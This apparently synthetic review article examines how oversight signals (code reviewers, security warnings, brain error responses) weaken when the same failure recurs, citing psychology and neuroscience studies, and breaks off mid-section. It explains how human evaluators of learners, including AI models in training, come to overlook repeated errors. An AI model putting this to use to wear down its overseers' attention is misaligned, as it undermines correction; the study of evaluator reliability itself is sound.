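# Habituation of oversight signals to recurring failures

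## What it means for an oversight signal to habituate

A senior programmer reviews a junior colleague's code. The colleague forgets to check what users type into a form, a mistake that can let attackers in, and the reviewer sends the code back with a sharp note. The colleague makes the same mistake the next week and keeps making it. The twentieth time, the reviewer reads the faulty line and approves the code. The mistake is as dangerous as it was the first time, so the reviewer has most likely changed.

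One possible explanation is habituation, the psychological term for a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that isn't caused by tired senses or muscles. Nearly every organism shows it, including those with very primitive nervous systems. It is usually helpful, because most of what recurs in an animal's surroundings needs no response, but it is less obviously helpful when someone's response is supposed to correct a problem.

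The reviewer in this story is an evaluator, the person, group or program that judges a learner's behaviour. The junior colleague is the learner, the system or person whose behaviour the evaluator's response changes. A learner could also be a trainee surgeon or an AI model in training. An oversight signal is any response to an error that can be used to correct it, such as the sharp note, a low rating, an answered alarm, a refusal, a halted rocket launch, or the brain response that precedes any of these. A recurring failure is the same kind of error, made again by the same agent. A colleague who makes twenty different mistakes has a high error rate but no recurring failure. The difference matters because habituation is specific to a particular stimulus.

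Almost all the classical evidence on habituation concerns tones, bells and taps on the skin. The subjects in those experiments did not have to correct what they were responding to, but a reviewer does. Applying the results to a reviewer is an inference, and some parts of it are safer than others.

### The classical criteria

Thompson and Spencer drew up the standard list of habituation's nine features in 1966, and Davis and Egger reproduce it in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth feature. In *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) describe a lasting consensus on the features but no similar agreement on what explains them.

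Davis and Egger give the example of a cat that hears a bell. At first the cat turns its head toward the sound, but after many rings it hardly turns at all. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn as it did before. This recovery rules out dulled hearing or a tired neck, since either would have kept the cat from turning. Recordings from the first relay of the auditory system are consistent with this, because the bell still evokes the same electrical activity there after the cat has stopped turning its head.

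A response can decline for reasons other than habituation, so the remaining criteria are more useful for identifying it. After a break from the stimulus, the response returns at least in part (spontaneous recovery), so a reviewer back from two weeks' holiday should object again. A different stimulus can also restore the response to the original one (dishabituation), so a reviewer who has just dealt with a break-in on another system might react afresh to the old mistake. The decline is also fairly specific, spreading to similar stimuli but much less to dissimilar ones, so the reviewer should still react to a leaked password while ignoring the missing check. Finally, weak stimuli lose their effect sooner than strong ones, and the response to a very intense stimulus may not visibly decline.

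That last criterion is less reassuring for oversight than it seems, because grave failures may not keep drawing a response. In 1968, Davis and Wagner exposed animals to strong or weak tones, then tested them all at the same intensity. The animals that had heard strong tones had lost more of their response. Responses to strong tones had seemed resistant to habituation during the repetitions only because a strong tone provokes a bigger reaction at any stage.

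The spacing of repetitions can mislead in the same way. Pinto, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *ERPs Studies of Short- and Long-Term Habituation in Humans*, describe an experiment by Gatchel in which people heard 15 sounds, either 20 or 100 seconds apart, while electrodes recorded the sweat response of their skin. The response fell further in the 20-second group, but 15 minutes later the 100-second group showed more habituation. *Habituation: It's not what you think it is* criticizes the field more generally, arguing that a decline during repetition is a poor measure of what an animal has learned, and that groups with different histories need a common test afterwards.

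Twenty serious failures spread over twenty weeks might therefore weaken a reviewer's response more lastingly than twenty trivial ones in an afternoon, even though the afternoon's failures would appear to weaken it more at the time. No one has shown this for reviewers, and results from intervals of seconds may not hold for intervals of weeks.

Repeated cycles of decline and recovery also tend to make each new decline faster or deeper. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested this in people who saw computer security warnings over five days. Attention to the warnings fell within a day and partly recovered overnight. The overnight recovery shrank over the course of the study in the eye-tracking data, but the brain scans, which measure repetition suppression (reduced neural activity when a stimulus repeats), did not confirm this. A security warning is much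 closer to an oversight setting than a tone is, but it is a message about a possible danger, not an error by an agent the viewer is judging.

### Sensitization and the dual-process theory

Repetition can also make a response stronger, which is called sensitization. In *Habituation: A dual-process theory*, Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed that a repeated stimulus triggers both habituation and sensitization. Habituation weakens the response in the pathway the stimulus travels, while sensitization raises the arousal of the whole organism and so strengthens its response to almost any stimulus. The two processes develop independently, and the observed behaviour is their net result.

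*Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* summarises the theory that sensitization tends to dominate early in a series and habituation later, so a response can rise for a few repeats before it falls. A reviewer who is angrier the third time than the first fits this pattern and may still stop caring. Davis and Egger add that sensitization may wear off sooner than habituation, so a strong response today can hide habituation that shows up next week.

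In the dual-process account, dishabituation is just sensitization: a new stimulus raises arousal, which strengthens the response to any stimulus. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, tested this with 24 students. Each heard ten identical tones 13 to 15 seconds apart, then one tone of a different pitch, then the old tone again. The skin response fell over the ten tones and rose to the odd one. When the old tone returned, the response was still larger than it had been just before the odd tone. General arousal also rose. But the students whose arousal rose most were not reliably the ones whose response recovered most (the correlations were about 0.2), and Steiner and Barry concluded that the odd tone had disrupted habituation itself. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 to be significant on the test they used, so their result weakens the dual-process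 explanation of dishabituation but doesn't rule it out.

In one condition of the same experiment, the students had to count the tones silently and report the total, which is the closest this classical work comes to testing a stimulus that matters. Counting made the responses larger, and they declined somewhat less over the ten tones, but they still declined. If this carries over to oversight, giving an evaluator a reason to pay attention will strengthen the oversight signal and reduce its decline, but will not stop the decline.

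A rival theory, Allan Wagner's "sometimes opponent processes" model, emphasizes memory. A stimulus activates a set of mental elements, which then enter a refractory state and only slowly become available again, so a stimulus repeated too soon activates fewer of them. In one of Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues' simulations, the second response peaked at about half the height of the first. The model attributes longer-lasting habituation to the surroundings. The animal learns to associate a place with the stimulus and expects it there, and an expected stimulus has less effect. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the context in which it took place. A reviewer who no longer reacts to the missing check inside the usual review software might react to it on a printed page.

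### The decay curve

Thompson and Spencer observed that the decline usually follows a negative exponential, steep at first and then flatter. A simple formula captures it:

r(n) = r_floor + (r_0 − r_floor) λ^n

Here r_0 is the response to the first failure, n is the number of repeats since then, and r_floor is the level at which the response settles. λ, which is between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the response and r_floor that remains after each repeat.

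Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer's first reaction has a strength of 100, the floor is 20 and λ is 0.8. After 5 repeats the reaction is 20 + 80 × 0.8^5, or about 46. After 10 it is about 29. At the twentieth failure, which is the nineteenth repeat, it is about 21 and can barely fall further.

Reviewers, though, approve or object rather than report a number like 46. Suppose this one objects only when the reaction is above 40. The formula gives 41 after six repeats and 37 after seven, so the colleague gets seven objections in a row and then an approval. Because the objections stop abruptly even though the reaction fades gradually, someone who saw only the decisions might think that the reviewer had suddenly changed policy.

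The floor and the rate of recovery matter more to the learner than how fast the reaction fades. With a floor of 45, this reviewer would never stop objecting, however many times the failure recurred. The 2009 criteria allow the floor to be zero or higher. If a weekend restores half of what the reviewer has lost, a reaction of 29 on Friday becomes 64 on Monday, and the objections resume. A colleague who makes the mistake once a month may always face a reviewer whose reaction has almost fully recovered. The formula leaves out recovery and any early rise from sensitization, so it describes only one unbroken series of failures.

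### Other reasons an evaluator might stop objecting

Habituation is hard to distinguish from several other changes using the approval record alone. The reviewer may be tired, or may have come to demand more evidence before objecting, learned something true about the colleague, or decided that objecting is pointless. Each calls for a different remedy, and rest, for example, won't help a reviewer who has given up on objecting.

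Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty, helps separate some of these. Every submission gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty code gives more on average than sound code, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a fall in the share of faults caught can come from lower sensitivity or a higher criterion.

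A reviewer's d′ and criterion are calculated from how often the reviewer objects to faulty code and how often to sound code. Each rate is converted into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 84% becomes +1 and 16% becomes −1. d′ is the converted rate for faulty code minus the converted rate for sound code, and the criterion is minus half the sum of the two converted rates.

| Reviewer | Objections to faulty code | Objections to sound code | d′ | c |
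|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| After a loss of sensitivity | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| After a move to a stricter criterion | 69 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |

Both changes let the same 31 faults through. Only the number of objections to sound code distinguishes them: it rises when the reviewer can no longer tell good code from bad, and falls when the reviewer has become more reluctant to object. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that if false objections were already near zero, they have no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity. Many careful evaluators probably make that few false objections.

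Habituation to one kind of mistake should have a narrower effect. A reviewer habituated to missing checks would overlook more of them, but would still catch leaked passwords and would object to sound code about as often as before.

**Fatigue and loss of vigilance.** Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people who watch for occasional brief signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. An interruption does not distinguish this decline from habituation, because it can reverse both. Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline. A better test is to see whether the reviewer also misses a mistake that has never come up before. Late in a long shift, a tired reviewer will miss it, whereas a habituated one should catch it. Moving the familiar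 mistake to the start of the day also helps distinguish the two, provided that the reviewer has not recovered from habituation overnight.

Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found a stricter response criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. A commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and attributed the decline to the criterion and the lapses. One of the older theories in Klein and Feltmate's review explains the loss of vigilance partly by habituation, so the two concepts have never been clearly separate.

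**A shifted criterion.** One explanation for the stricter criterion in vigilance tasks is that people start out overestimating how often signals will come, then discover that they are rare and respond less often. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets from 2% to 36%. As targets became more common, people made more correct detections and more false alarms, which means that they needed less evidence to respond. By this logic, the reviewer should become quicker to object to a colleague who keeps failing.

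A reviewer might still, for other reasons, demand more evidence before objecting, such as when a release deadline is close or they want to avoid another quarrel. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for cases where a whole organisation comes to treat a departure from its standard as acceptable. If a reviewer's standard shifts generally, they object less to everything, including sound code. A shift for only one kind of mistake is harder to tell from habituation, which is also specific. Time away is then the more useful clue, because a fortnight's holiday should revive a habituated reaction but leave a settled standard unchanged.

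Sometimes a reviewer is right to react less because its belief has changed for a good reason. For example, another program may now filter whatever users type, so the missing check does no harm. A reviewer with a reason like this can usually state it, and someone else can verify it. The reaction should also return when the facts change. If an engineer removes the filter, a reviewer who knows about it should start objecting that same day, without needing a rest or a distraction.

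A reviewer who sees repeated failures does learn about the colleague, but little of that information justifies silence. The failures are evidence that the colleague will fail again, which makes the next failure less surprising but no less serious, and is arguably a reason to object harder. However, Wagner's account also attributes lasting habituation to expectation, so a reviewer can learn what the colleague is like and stop reacting at the same time. Changing the setting can help distinguish the two, because the reviewer's belief about the colleague should carry over to a new project with new software, while habituation that depends on the old surroundings should weaken.

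After nineteen notes with no effect, a reviewer may reasonably decide that objecting is useless and stop, even though they still see the mistake and mind it. They would privately rate it as severe as they did on the first day, and they would object again if their objections had consequences, for instance if a manager began to block every release they flagged. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as involuntary and outside awareness, which makes self-report a poor way to detect it. Giving up is a choice, and people can generally report their choices if they feel safe doing so. Giving up can also lead to habituation, because a reviewer who has stopped objecting has less reason to read the line closely, and after enough months their private rating may start to fall as well.

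## Why the brain responds less to a repeated warning

The brain areas that process a sight, such as a line of code under review, usually become less active once the sight is familiar. This is repetition suppression, which Vance and colleagues measured and treat as a neural form of habituation. Researchers have found it with electrodes in single cells, with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) and with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. It can occur when the two showings are a few milliseconds or several days apart.

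Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse perception. People generally identify a repeated object faster and more accurately than a new one, and according to *Enhanced inter-regional coupling of neural responses and repetition suppression provide separate contributions*, this benefit can last for months or even years. A drop in activity on a brain scan therefore can't show by itself whether someone has stopped looking properly at a warning or recognised it at once.

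### Four explanations of repetition suppression

*Habituation, Adaptation and Prediction Processes in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* describes three models that go back to a 2006 article by Grill-Spector, Henson and Martin. To see how they differ, suppose a warning appears on a screen and 1,000 neurons fire ten times each, for a total of 10,000 spikes. When the warning appears again, the total is only 7,000.

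In the fatigue model, all 1,000 neurons respond but fire only seven times each instead of ten, because a neuron that has just fired a lot is harder to excite for a while. In the sharpening model, the 300 neurons that match the warning least well stop responding, and the other 700 fire as before. In the facilitation model, stronger connections between the neurons let the network finish sooner, so each neuron fires at its old rate but for only 70% as long. An fMRI scan would show about the same drop in each case, because it adds up the activity of many thousands of neurons over several seconds. Yet a reviewer might recognise the warning as well as ever after sharpening or facilitation, while fatigue suggests that the rest of the brain receives a weaker signal.

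Unlike the previous three explanations, the fourth, predictive coding, holds that the activity represents the part of the input that the brain failed to predict. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* (Walsh, McGovern and colleagues, 2020) describes how this would work. Higher areas of the brain hold a model of whatever is causing the input from the eyes, and they send predictions of that input to lower areas. Input that matches the prediction is cancelled, and the lower areas pass up only the remainder, called the prediction error. The higher areas use this error to revise the model until little error remains. In this account, an unexpected warning produces a large error, but by its tenth appearance the model predicts it well, so most of the input cancels and activity falls.

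Walsh and colleagues consider adaptation, a local change in how readily neurons respond, to be as plausible an explanation of repetition suppression as expectation. Both explanations predict that the response will fall with repetition, so observing that fall doesn't distinguish between them. A better test would keep the repetition the same and vary only how much people expect it.

### Repetition or expectation?

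If repetition itself causes the suppression, a reviewer's response to failures that look different each time should be largely unaffected. If expectation causes it, a colleague who fails predictably could weaken that response, however different the failures look.

*Neural repetition suppression reflects fulfilled perceptual expectations* (Summerfield, Trittschuh and Monti, 2008) started the modern argument. People in an fMRI scanner saw pairs of faces in which the second face either repeated the first or differed from it. Repetitions made up 75% of trials in some blocks and 25% in others. In the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, suppression (the smaller response to a repeated face) was greater in the blocks where repetitions were common, although a repeated face was physically the same event in both. The researchers concluded that suppression reflects a smaller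 prediction error. The review *Repetition suppression* lists later studies that found the same pattern with tones, simple shapes, voices, touch and objects.

Other laboratories did not find this effect of repetition probability. Kaliukhovich and Vogels recorded from neurons in monkeys that saw everyday objects and abstract patterns, and found that the probability of a repetition did not affect suppression. Kovács and colleagues found the same for everyday objects in people. Mayrhauser and colleagues did find an effect for line drawings, and suggested that the earlier human study had varied the probabilities too little. In that study, repetitions made up 60% of trials in one kind of block and 20% in the other. Kovács and Vogels (2014), in *When does repetition suppression depend on repetition probability?*, replied that a fifth of the trials were targets for a separate task. Among the remaining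 trials, the repetition rates were 75% and 25%, the same as in the face studies. They also noted that Mayrhauser and colleagues had found their effect only in the left hemisphere, while the right showed the same suppression in both kinds of block.

Kovács and Vogels raise a further problem that also affects the positive results. Suppression is the difference between two responses, so it can grow in two ways. If a changed face evokes a response of 100 and a repeated face 80, the suppression is 20. If it rises to 30 when repetitions are common, the response to the repeated face may have fallen to 70, or the response to the now surprising changed face may have risen to 110. The second pattern seems to have been more frequent in the fMRI studies that found an effect of probability. That would be much less worrying for a reviewer, because a familiar mistake would evoke the same response as before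 and an unfamiliar one would evoke a stronger response.

Some suppression also remains when the repetition is unexpected. In *Unsuppressible Repetition Suppression and exemplar-specific Expectation Suppression in the Fusiform Face Area*, volunteers first learned, without being told to, that certain faces followed certain others. Faces they could predict from these pairings evoked smaller responses than faces they could not. But the response still fell when a face repeated unexpectedly, whereas under a pure prediction-error account it should have risen. This suggests that repetition and expectation reduce the response through partly independent processes.

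The timing of brain responses gives some support to the view that repetition and expectation have separate effects. According to *Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding*, magnetic recordings of responses to sounds show the effect of repetition mostly 40 to 60 milliseconds after the sound begins, and the effect of expectation at 100 to 200 milliseconds. The separation is less clear in vision. The EEG study *Prediction error and repetition suppression have distinct effects on neural representations* used striped patches and found repetition effects from 79 to 230 milliseconds and again from 250 to 540.

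Most of these experiments repeat a stimulus immediately, whereas a mistake may come back after a week of other work. Kronbichler, Said-Yürekli and Kronbichler (2018), in *Perceptual Expectations of Object Stimuli Modulate Repetition Suppression*, put other items between the first and second showings of an object. Suppression in the left occipital cortex was still strongest when people expected the repetition. Utzerath, St. John-Saaltink and colleagues (2017), in *Repetition suppression to objects is modulated by stimulus-specific expectations*, found that suppression depends on what people expect of a specific object, not only on a general expectation of repetition.

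Kovács and Vogels propose that suppression is mostly local adaptation, which expectation or surprise modifies under some conditions. Their proposal fits the results better than either extreme. Attention is probably one of the conditions, since one fMRI study found the effect of probability only when people were attending to the stimuli. However, *Evaluating the evidence for expectation suppression in the visual system* warns that surprise, attention, adaptation and novelty can all imitate or inflate an effect of expectation, and they are hard to remove from an experiment. A reviewer who reads a colleague's code attentively and has learned to expect a certain mistake meets the conditions under which expectation seems to matter, but no one has tested this in code review.

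### Security warnings over a week

Unlike faces and striped patches, computer security warnings signal that something is wrong. A group centred on Brigham Young University has studied how the brain responds when people see these warnings repeatedly. In two single-session experiments published in 2016, Anderson and colleagues found that visual brain activity and the number of times people's eyes came to rest on a warning both fell with repetition. Both fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. Much of the drop had occurred after only two or three exposures.

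The five-day study by Vance and colleagues extended this work with 15 people. Each day the participants lay in an fMRI scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated the severity of what each warning described. Twenty warnings looked the same at all four of their daily showings. Another 20 came in four versions: one with an added symbol, one with a red background, one that jiggled and one that zoomed in. Anderson and colleagues had picked these four from 12 because they held attention best in the scanner.

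Activity in the visual areas fell over the four showings within a day. Across days, the clearest decline was in the insula on both sides of the brain, a region that other research links to arousal and the anticipation of bad events. People made an average of 9.1 fixations, or pauses of the eye, per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of about 19%. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 with each further showing of an unchanging warning and by 0.20 when the warning's appearance varied, so varying the appearance slowed the decline by roughly a third.

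Across both kinds of warning, four showings in a day reduced fixations by about 0.76. A night away restored 0.37 on average, roughly half of the loss. Fixations recovered no more overnight for the varied warnings than for the others. The eye-tracking evidence that recovery shrinks is weaker than it first appears, because the test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10 on an ordinary two-sided test.

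The scanner experiment did not measure whether participants obeyed the warnings, and an evaluator could glance at a warning less often and still obey it. The experiment also used 160 warnings a day, far more than most people see.

### Three weeks of warnings on a phone

For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told the student participants that it had no connection with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were not: charging a credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The students were told not to install any app that requested one of these four, and they had to pass a quiz on them before they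 began. They also knew that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

The analysis covered 102 people, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings each weekday. Fifty-five always saw the same design. The other 47 saw a design that changed at random each time, drawn from a set of four that the researchers replaced every four days. In both groups, people refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the refusal rate had dropped to 55% for the group with the unchanging design and 76% for the other group.

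In the fitted model, each additional warning multiplied the odds of refusing a risky app by about 0.973 with the unchanging design and about 0.988 with the varied design. These small reductions compound. The average participant saw 71 warnings, and 0.973 to the 71st power is about 0.14, which lowers the model's starting odds of 8 to 1 to almost even. That is a refusal rate a little above 50%, close to what Vance and colleagues observed. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, though this result too passes the usual significance threshold only on a one-sided test.

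Refusals might also have fallen because participants learned that the warnings were false, since nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect and accept it as a possible alternative explanation. They answer that the varied warnings were just as false and yet kept most of their effect. This is a good argument that appearance mattered, since false alarms alone can't explain a gap of 21 percentage points between two groups when neither came to harm. But it doesn't show how much of the roughly 11-point decline common to both groups came from habituation. Some participants may also have refused less because they grew tired of looking for another app after each refusal.

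At the end, participants rated their concern about each permission on a scale from 1 to 7. The risky permissions, such as deleting photos, averaged 6.0 and the harmless ones 2.0. Yet by then, participants were installing more than a third of the apps that asked for a risky permission. Plausibly, many of them no longer read the box closely enough to notice the request. The ratings are weak evidence of stable concern, because there were no earlier ratings to compare them with and the quiz had taught everyone the right answer. Still, they suggest that people hadn't simply stopped minding.

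An experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, supports that reading. People saw the same dialogue box many times in quick succession, and when its message then changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third. So people who are habituated to the look of a warning can miss a message they have never seen before.

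### Warnings compared with neutral images

If the brain treated a warning as important, its response might weaken less with repetition than its response to an ordinary picture. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) tested this. In a single fMRI session, 22 people saw 20 security warnings and 20 neutral screenshots of programs such as Word and Excel, six times each in random order. Another 20 screenshots appeared only once. The participants' only task was to press a button to say whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience.

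Activity changed with repetition in 15 brain regions. It fell in 13 of them, including the visual areas, parts of the frontal lobe and the right anterior insula. The decline was much the same for warnings and neutral images, except in parts of the visual system, where the response to neutral images started higher and dropped more steeply. Kirwan and colleagues conclude that the negative meaning people have learned to attach to security warnings is not enough to overcome habituation.

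They also checked whether people were merely getting tired, which would have weakened responses to the screenshots that appeared only once as well. In nearly every region, these new images evoked more activity than the sixth showing of the repeated ones. The only exception was the response to warnings in the right anterior insula. This doesn't necessarily indicate fatigue, because warnings evoked more activity there than neutral images to begin with, so a warning seen six times may still have matched a new screenshot.

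Activity rose in the two remaining regions, the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex. Both belong to the default mode network, a set of areas that tend to become more active when people disengage from a task and let their minds wander. This is some of the more useful evidence that repetition suppression is not entirely benign. If the brain were only processing familiar warnings more efficiently, there would be no particular reason for mind wandering to increase. The evidence is indirect, though, because the network also becomes active for other reasons and nobody asked the participants what they were thinking about.

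The activity was still declining at the sixth showing, so we can't tell from this experiment where it would level off. The stakes were also low, since the participants knew the warnings were mock-ups that had nothing to do with their own computers.

### One picture, 800 times

An EEG experiment with far more repetitions gives a different impression. Schupp, Flösch and Flaisch (2024), in *A case‐by‐case analysis of EPN and LPP components*, showed 16 students three pictures: one erotic, one of a mutilated body and one of a person in an everyday setting. The students passively watched each picture 800 times, for about a tenth of a second each time. The researchers measured two features of the scalp recording that are normally larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones. The early posterior negativity occurs over the back of the head roughly 150 to 350 milliseconds after a picture appears.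 The late positive potential begins at about 300 milliseconds and is larger for pictures that matter more to the viewer.

The students' brains kept responding more strongly to the emotional pictures than to the neutral one. The late potential was 0.61 microvolts larger for the erotic picture and 0.57 microvolts larger for the mutilated body, and neither gap shrank significantly over the 800 showings. The early gap for the erotic picture grew slightly. When each student was analyzed separately, only one showed a declining late response to the erotic picture, and only one to the mutilated body. The students' ratings of how arousing and unpleasant the pictures were did not change reliably either.

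But the late potential did get smaller overall, by 0.2 to 0.3 microvolts for emotional and neutral pictures together. Kirwan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the insula, where responses to both warnings and neutral images fell but the difference between them showed no reliable change over six repetitions. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a total response can fall while the part that marks a stimulus as important stays about the same size.

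The 800 repetitions may be weaker evidence than they appear, because Schupp and colleagues tested for a steady trend across the whole series, and most habituation happens early. If a response lost a fifth of its remaining excess with every repeat, as in the previous section's example, nearly all of its decline would be over after 20 showings, and a test for a linear trend across 800 would barely detect it. The late effect was smaller than is usual in studies that use many different pictures. An early loss would produce this, but the choice of pictures might also explain it. Several earlier experiments found that the emotional advantage shrinks with repetition, though it remained significant even after two separate sessions of 80 repetitions each.

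Immediate repetition had a stronger effect. The mutilated body evoked a clearly larger late potential than a neutral picture when both followed a neutral picture, but this difference disappeared when both followed the mutilated body. Part of the loss comes from comparing a repeated picture with one that had just changed. Even so, the result suggests that a close run of identical events can briefly suppress the brain's response to their significance, and that one different event in between may be enough to restore it.

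A mutilated body is also an unusually powerful stimulus that people react to without training, whereas a missing input check means nothing to someone who hasn't learned what an attacker could do with it. Learned significance may fade in a way that innate significance does not, and the decline in the insula's response over five days of security warnings is compatible with that. Vance and colleagues' analysis of that decline compared warnings only with other warnings, so it can't show whether people responded less to warnings in particular or to everything on the screen.

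### A repeated image and a recurring failure

An evaluator might habituate to the stimulus, such as the look of a box or a line of text, or to its significance, which is that something is wrong and that it matters. There is strong evidence from several methods that responses to the stimulus fade. The evidence that responses to its significance fade is weaker, and some of the most direct measurements show them holding steady. An evaluator might therefore overlook a failure that they would still judge as severely as before if someone pointed it out.

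The security studies are mainly about the stimulus, because a repeated warning is a repeated image, with the same shape and the same buttons. A recurring failure often looks different each time. When the junior colleague forgets to check what users type, the mistake may be in a login page one week and a payment form the next, with different code around it. The reviewer's visual system has never processed that exact screen before, so there is little reason to expect the kind of suppression that depends on an identical image. If anything, the failure resembles the varied warnings, which people heeded for longer.

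That protection is limited, since refusals fell with the varied design too, from 87% to 76%. An evaluator who has seen many versions of the same mistake may also come to expect it, and if expectation contributes to suppression, a new setting won't remove its effect. Recurring failures can also lose their natural variety. If the reviewer's software marks every missing check with the same yellow triangle, the failures still differ, but the reviewer sees the same image each time, and the warning studies apply almost directly.

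A warning triangle is a message about a failure, and the person who sees it may never watch anyone fail. EEG studies of people observing another agent's errors are closer to the case of someone watching failures happen. A study of monkeys gives one small reason to doubt that the brain's response to watched actions fades with repetition as its response to pictures does. *Do monkey F5 mirror neurons show changes in firing rate* reports recordings from cells that fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees someone else act. Their firing did not drop significantly from the first to the second viewing of the same action and, if anything, tended to rise slightly. However, those actions were not mistakes, and the monkeys had no reason to correct them.

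## The brain's error signal when an observed agent keeps failing

When a person watches someone press the wrong key, or sees a robot arm move away from its target, the voltage at the top of their scalp changes within about a third of a second. This is an error-related potential (ErrP), the pattern in scalp EEG that follows an error a person makes or notices. It is one of the earliest measurable oversight signals because it appears before the observer says or does anything. Engineers already use ErrPs to train robots, so a robot that keeps failing gets less correction if the observer's ErrP weakens.

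### How researchers record an ErrP

The observer wears a cap of electrodes that pick up signals of a few microvolts (millionths of a volt). The response to a single error is small compared with the brain's other activity. Researchers therefore cut out a short stretch of the recording around each error, line the stretches up at the moment the error became visible, and average them, which tends to cancel out activity unrelated to the error. They do the same for correct actions and usually subtract one average from the other to see what is specific to errors.

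Averaging removes noise but hides change over time. An average over 170 errors can be the same whether the response held steady or started high and fell sharply. To detect habituation, researchers would have to average the early and late errors separately, which most of the experiments below did not do.

After a person's own error, a negative deflection called the error-related negativity (ERN) peaks within about 100 milliseconds. A slower positive deflection, the error positivity (Pe), usually follows. In 2004, van Schie and colleagues found a similar response in people who watched someone else make mistakes. Its early negative part is called the observed ERN (oERN), and its later positive part is called the observed Pe (oPe). Both tend to be smaller than the response to one's own errors, and they come later because the observer first has to see what the other person did.

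De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, treat the oERN as a sign that the brain has automatically detected an error, and the oPe as a sign that the person is aware of the error and has turned their attention to it. If they are right, and the oPe faded while the oERN persisted, an evaluator's brain would still be detecting the failures while the evaluator paid them less attention. These interpretations come mostly from studies of people's own errors, though, and the peaks are not very consistent. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, tried to work out which peaks to expect from each type of error but could not, because even similar tasks had produced different ones.

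*Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reports that people tend to have smaller error-related potentials when they monitor a device than when they control it. An evaluator who only watches may therefore have a weaker signal even before any failure recurs.

### Why an expected failure should evoke less

An influential theory holds that the ErrP reflects a prediction error like those in predictive coding, except that the prediction is about what an agent will do, not what an image will look like. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes the version Holroyd and Coles published in 2002, in which dopamine neurons deep in the brain signal whether an event was better or worse than expected, and a worse-than-expected event produces the ERN. Other researchers think any unexpected event evokes the response, including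 an unexpected success.

To see what this implies, score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. An observer who has learned that an agent succeeds 90% of the time expects 0.9 on average, so a failure falls short by 0.9 and a success exceeds the expectation by only 0.1. The same sum for agents that fail more often gives:

| How often the agent fails | Surprise at a failure | Surprise at a success |
|---|---|---|
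| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In both versions of the theory, each failure evokes a smaller response as failures become more common. The versions make different predictions for agents that fail more than half the time. If the response reflects only the size of the surprise, such an agent's successes should evoke a larger response than its failures. If only disappointments produce the negative signal, failures should still evoke a larger negative signal than successes, however common the failures are.

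Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, varied what people expected without varying how often the observed agent failed. They analysed data from 33 people who watched a player guess which of two shells hid a ball after the shells had changed places several times. The observers could always see the ball. In half the blocks, they knew that the ball would switch shells without the player noticing, so they had reason to expect a wrong guess. The player, who was fictitious, guessed correctly half the time in every condition.

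A negative brain response that peaked about 160 milliseconds after a choice was smaller the more observers expected that choice, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the view that surprise drives the signal. But Albrecht and Bellebaum had predicted the effect in a later response, at around 335 milliseconds, which did not vary with expectation. The early effect therefore deserves less confidence than one they had predicted, and it was also fairly weak statistically (p = 0.034).

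### A weaker response to an agent that often fails

De Visser and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that frequent failures evoke a smaller error signal. Their participants watched four computer algorithms perform the easy task of judging whether an arrow pointed left or right. A small circle lit up on the side the algorithm chose, so a failure was a light on the wrong side. Two of the algorithms were right 90% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Participants watched each one for three rounds of 160 choices. To keep them paying attention, they were asked every 8 to 24 choices whether the last one was correct.

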